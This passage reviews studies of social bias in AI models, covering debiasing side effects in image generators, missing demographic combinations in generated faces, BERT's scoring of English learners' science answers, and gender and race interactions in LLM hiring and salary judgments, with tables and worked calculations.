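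Ghate and colleagues also report that bias often correlates with accuracy on 35 standard tasks, and here the distinction between things and people matters more:

| Test | Correlation between d and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 0.44 to 0.69 |
| Instruments and weapons | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Race | 0.35 with pictures only |
| Gender | −0.51 with pictures of people and words for pleasantness, −0.27 with text only |

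Most of the other correlations for groups of people were not significant. The strong correlations come from tests where the "bias" is close to common knowledge. A more accurate model will probably also learn that people like flowers. For gender, a positive d means that the model associates women more strongly than men with pleasantness, so the negative correlations mean that this association shifted towards men in more accurate models. The study is therefore weak evidence that accuracy in general comes with more social bias. It also doesn't measure amplification in the sense of the 2017 paper, because nobody calculated how strongly the training captions link each group with pleasantness.

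### When one attribute in a picture changes another

A prompt specifies only a few attributes, and the generator fills in the rest, so its learned correlations determine how changing one attribute affects the others. In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) first applied ITI-GEN, an existing method for making generated people more varied, to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They targeted eight attributes, one at a time, for 26 occupations. The method usually reduced the targeted bias, but another bias grew in over 29% of cases. Some of these increases are probably due to chance, since there were only 48 images per prompt.

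Their tool, an updated version of *BiasConnect*, predicts such side effects from changed prompts. To simulate equal variety in attribute x, it pools the pictures from prompts that name each value of x. Let $w_y$ be the distance between the mix of values for attribute y and an ideal mix, which is usually an equal one. The score is

$$IS_{xy}=w_y^{\text{before}}-w_y^{\text{after}}$$

so a negative score means that more variety in x makes y less balanced.

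In the original version of the score, the distance from an equal gender mix is the difference between the share of men and one half. The score for ethnicity and gender among athletes was −0.198, so the gender split moved about 20 percentage points further from equality. The −0.40 given earlier for the same example comes from the later version, which doubles the scale for attributes with two values.

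When Shukla and colleagues applied ITI-GEN, the predicted and observed effects had an average correlation of 0.65. In the original version, the correlation was 0.997 for nurses but only 0.40 for pharmacists. The scores also depend on the model that identifies attributes in the pictures, and randomly changing 5% of that model's outputs changed the scores by about 10%.

The choice of ideal matters even more. When the researchers replaced the equal mix with the mix in 48 real photographs of programmers, the effect of varying clothes on the bias in clothing changed from +0.88 to −0.79 in the Kandinsky generator. The real programmers mostly dressed informally, so more variety moved the pictures away from the new ideal. A developer who hasn't chosen an ideal cannot tell whether a change is an improvement.

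Shukla and colleagues use the scores in InterMit, a mitigation method that corrects one attribute at a time, choosing the one whose correction is likely to help most across all the attributes the user cares about. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, InterMit reduced the average bias to 0.33 in 2.38 steps, while ITI-GEN reached 0.52 in 3.15 steps. The comparison somewhat favours InterMit, because ITI-GEN is designed for at most three attributes and the tests used up to five.

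#### Rare combinations in generated faces

Looking at pairs of attributes can still miss a shortage in a combination of three. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, generated 56,000 faces with eight models from 2023 to 2025 and used a classifier to estimate gender, race and age. Young Black women made up an average of 1.3% of the faces from neutral prompts. If the three attributes were independent and each as common as in the world population, the figure would be 5.27%.

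In four of the eight models, fewer than 1% of the faces were Black, so checking race alone would reveal the problem. The other four are more informative. The table shows the percentage of faces with each attribute and the percentage that would have the combination if the attributes were independent.

| Model | Young | Female | Black | Young Black women, expected | Young Black women, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
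| FLUX | 78.5 | 36.0 | 8.8 | 2.49 | 1.90 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 97.4 | 17.2 | 13.9 | 2.33 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.1 | 12.7 | 20.1 | 2.10 | 1.70 |
| Wan2.1 | 98.1 | 47.2 | 20.0 | 9.26 | 6.40 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that FLUX, Stable Diffusion and Qwen suppress the combination beyond what the separate attributes explain. But out of 1,000 neutral faces per model, the shortfall is only about six for FLUX and four for Qwen, which could easily be chance. The shortfalls of 17 for Stable Diffusion and 29 for Wan2.1 are harder to attribute to chance. They treat Wan2.1 as the exception because it exceeds the world figure of 5.27%, but relative to its own output it has the largest shortfall in faces.

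Adding an emotion to the prompt changed the demographics of the generated faces. Words for negative emotions, such as "sad" and "fearful", shifted them towards White, middle-aged men. The prompt's language also affected Kolors, a Chinese model: 46.2% of its faces were women's for English prompts and 0.3% for Chinese ones, although the Chinese wording was neutral. The other Chinese models did not show this difference.

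Changing the setting seems to affect the people less. *ContextBias* (2026) measured how concentrated people's attributes were and found that the score rose slightly, from 0.457 to 0.499, when the prompt placed someone with a given role in an unrelated context. The role apparently still determines what the person looks like when the setting doesn't fit it.

These measurements describe default choices, and generators may still be able to draw a combination on request. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) steers a generator by adding a direction for race and a direction for gender to its representation of the prompt. For most combinations, adding the two directions produced the intended people about as often as using a single direction for the combination, differing by less than 3%. The directions for different groups overlapped, but their effects on the pictures were close to additive.

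### Scoring the answers of English learners

Language models can also confuse how somebody writes with what they know. *BRIDGE the Gap* studies short science answers by eighth-grade students in California, which human raters scored 0, 1 or 2. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers, and on the median question, 3.76% of English learners' answers received the top score.

Writing style helps identify English learners even among answers with the same score. A linear classifier using representations from BERT, a 2018 language model, could tell English learners' answers from other students' answers with the same score. Given a random answer from each group, it picked out the English learner's about 80% of the time. A scoring model can therefore treat fluent English as a sign that an answer deserves a high score.

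To imitate a small testing programme, the researchers took five questions with about 200,000 answers each and trained BERT on 1% of the training data, roughly 1,400 answers per question. The gap between the groups in top scores was 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points (3% to 9%) wider in BERT's scores than in the human scores. The increase was small but statistically significant for every question.

Their method, BRIDGE, creates more top-scoring answers by English learners:

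1. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, takes the scientific content of a top-scoring answer by a fluent student.
2. It rewrites this content in the style of an actual answer by an English learner.
3. A classifier trained to recognize artificial answers removes the less convincing ones.

The table compares BRIDGE with other ways of adding 20 answers to the training set, averaged over the five questions.

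| Added answers | Amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 1.19 |
| Copies of existing answers | 1.17 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o | 1.31 |
| Real answers from the unused data | 0.90 |
| BRIDGE | 0.67 |

Twenty answers is a large addition, because the training sets probably contained only about 5 to 26 top-scoring answers by English learners. All four methods changed the balance between group and score by the same amount, but copying existing answers had almost no effect. The model evidently needed new examples of good answers in this style rather than more weight on the old ones.

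The effect varied widely between questions. BRIDGE reduced amplification from 0.97 points to −0.14 on one question, but on another amplification rose slightly, from 1.56 to 1.70, and real answers did no better. The results also varied between training runs by about as much as many of the improvements, so it isn't clear that artificial answers are better than real ones. Overall accuracy changed by no more than a quarter of a percentage point.

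BRIDGE assumes that content and style are separable, which is reasonable for a science question. In a writing test, the score should also measure style, so the same correction could remove a legitimate signal.

### Do identity cues reinforce each other in hiring?

A résumé can reveal gender through the name, pronouns and choice of adjectives at once. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,484 résumés to five language models and asked them to suggest a suitable salary. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, from 2022 and 2024. Each résumé had versions for two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. For every model in both roles, the average suggested salary was higher for the male versions,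 by 1.0% to 2.8%.

One experiment independently varied two gender cues in 300 résumés, the header (name, title and pronouns) and the description (words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women). Descriptions coded as male raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role, while male headers clearly raised it in only four. Where the header had a detectable effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

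In this design the two effects add up to the whole gap exactly, but that is a matter of algebra. Write $S_{hd}$ for the salary with header h and description d, each male (m) or female (f). The effects are

$$\text{header}=\tfrac12\big[(S_{mm}-S_{fm})+(S_{mf}-S_{ff})\big]$$

$$\text{description}=\tfrac12\big[(S_{mm}-S_{mf})+(S_{fm}-S_{ff})\big]$$

and their sum is always $S_{mm}-S_{ff}$. Suppose a model suggests $104,000 when both cues are male and $100,000 in the other three cases. Each effect is then $2,000 and the sum is $4,000, although neither male cue makes any difference without the other. What would reveal this is the *interaction*, $S_{mm}-S_{mf}-S_{fm}+S_{ff}$, which is $4,000 here and zero if the cues simply add up. The division of the gap between header and description therefore doesn't show whether the cues reinforce each other.

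Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, provide more direct evidence. They asked six small models from 2024 and 2025, with at most eight billion parameters, to act as recruiters and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The researchers varied the candidate's stated race and the wording of the advertisement, which either welcomed diversity or used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit".

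| Candidate | Inclusive wording | Exclusionary wording | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |

The drop was more than twice as large for Black candidates as for White ones. It would be the same in every row if the effects of race and wording were additive, so the two attributes interact. Black candidates started well above White candidates and remained slightly above them even with exclusionary wording, so the interaction is not two disadvantages compounding.

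The pattern was worse when the models played job seekers and rated their own interest. Exclusionary wording lowered interest from 8.48 to 6.88 for Black personas and from 8.11 to 7.42 for White personas, so the Black personas went from more interested than the White ones to less interested. When no race was stated, interest fell by 0.73, about as much as for the White personas.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi also combined race with gender in this role. Gender changed the scores by at most 0.16 points within a racial group. In a statistical test, they detected no interaction under either kind of wording, so the combined effect of race and gender in these models did not detectably exceed the sum of their separate effects. The test could have missed an interaction, especially with only 20 advertisements per model.

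Larger models have behaved differently. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2025 audit with over 360,000 résumés in which models including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave Black men lower scores but favoured Black women. The effect of race depended on gender, so neither attribute alone would describe it. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), the combined effects of race and gender also varied with the platform and the type of résumé.

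Some reported intersectional bias can arise without an interaction between attributes. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) uses the *impact ratio*, a group's rate of favourable results divided by that of the most favoured group. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. GPT-4o had a ratio of almost exactly 1 for gender but a substantial gap for race, and every language model in the study fell below 0.80 when groups were defined by both attributes. Separate effects of gender and race can produce a ratio this low. If women receive favourable results 0.90 times as often as men in every racial group, and one racial group receives them 0.85 times as often as another for both genders, the ratio for women in the less favoured group is 0.90 × 0.85, or 0.765, which is below 0.80 even though the ratio for each attribute alone is above it.
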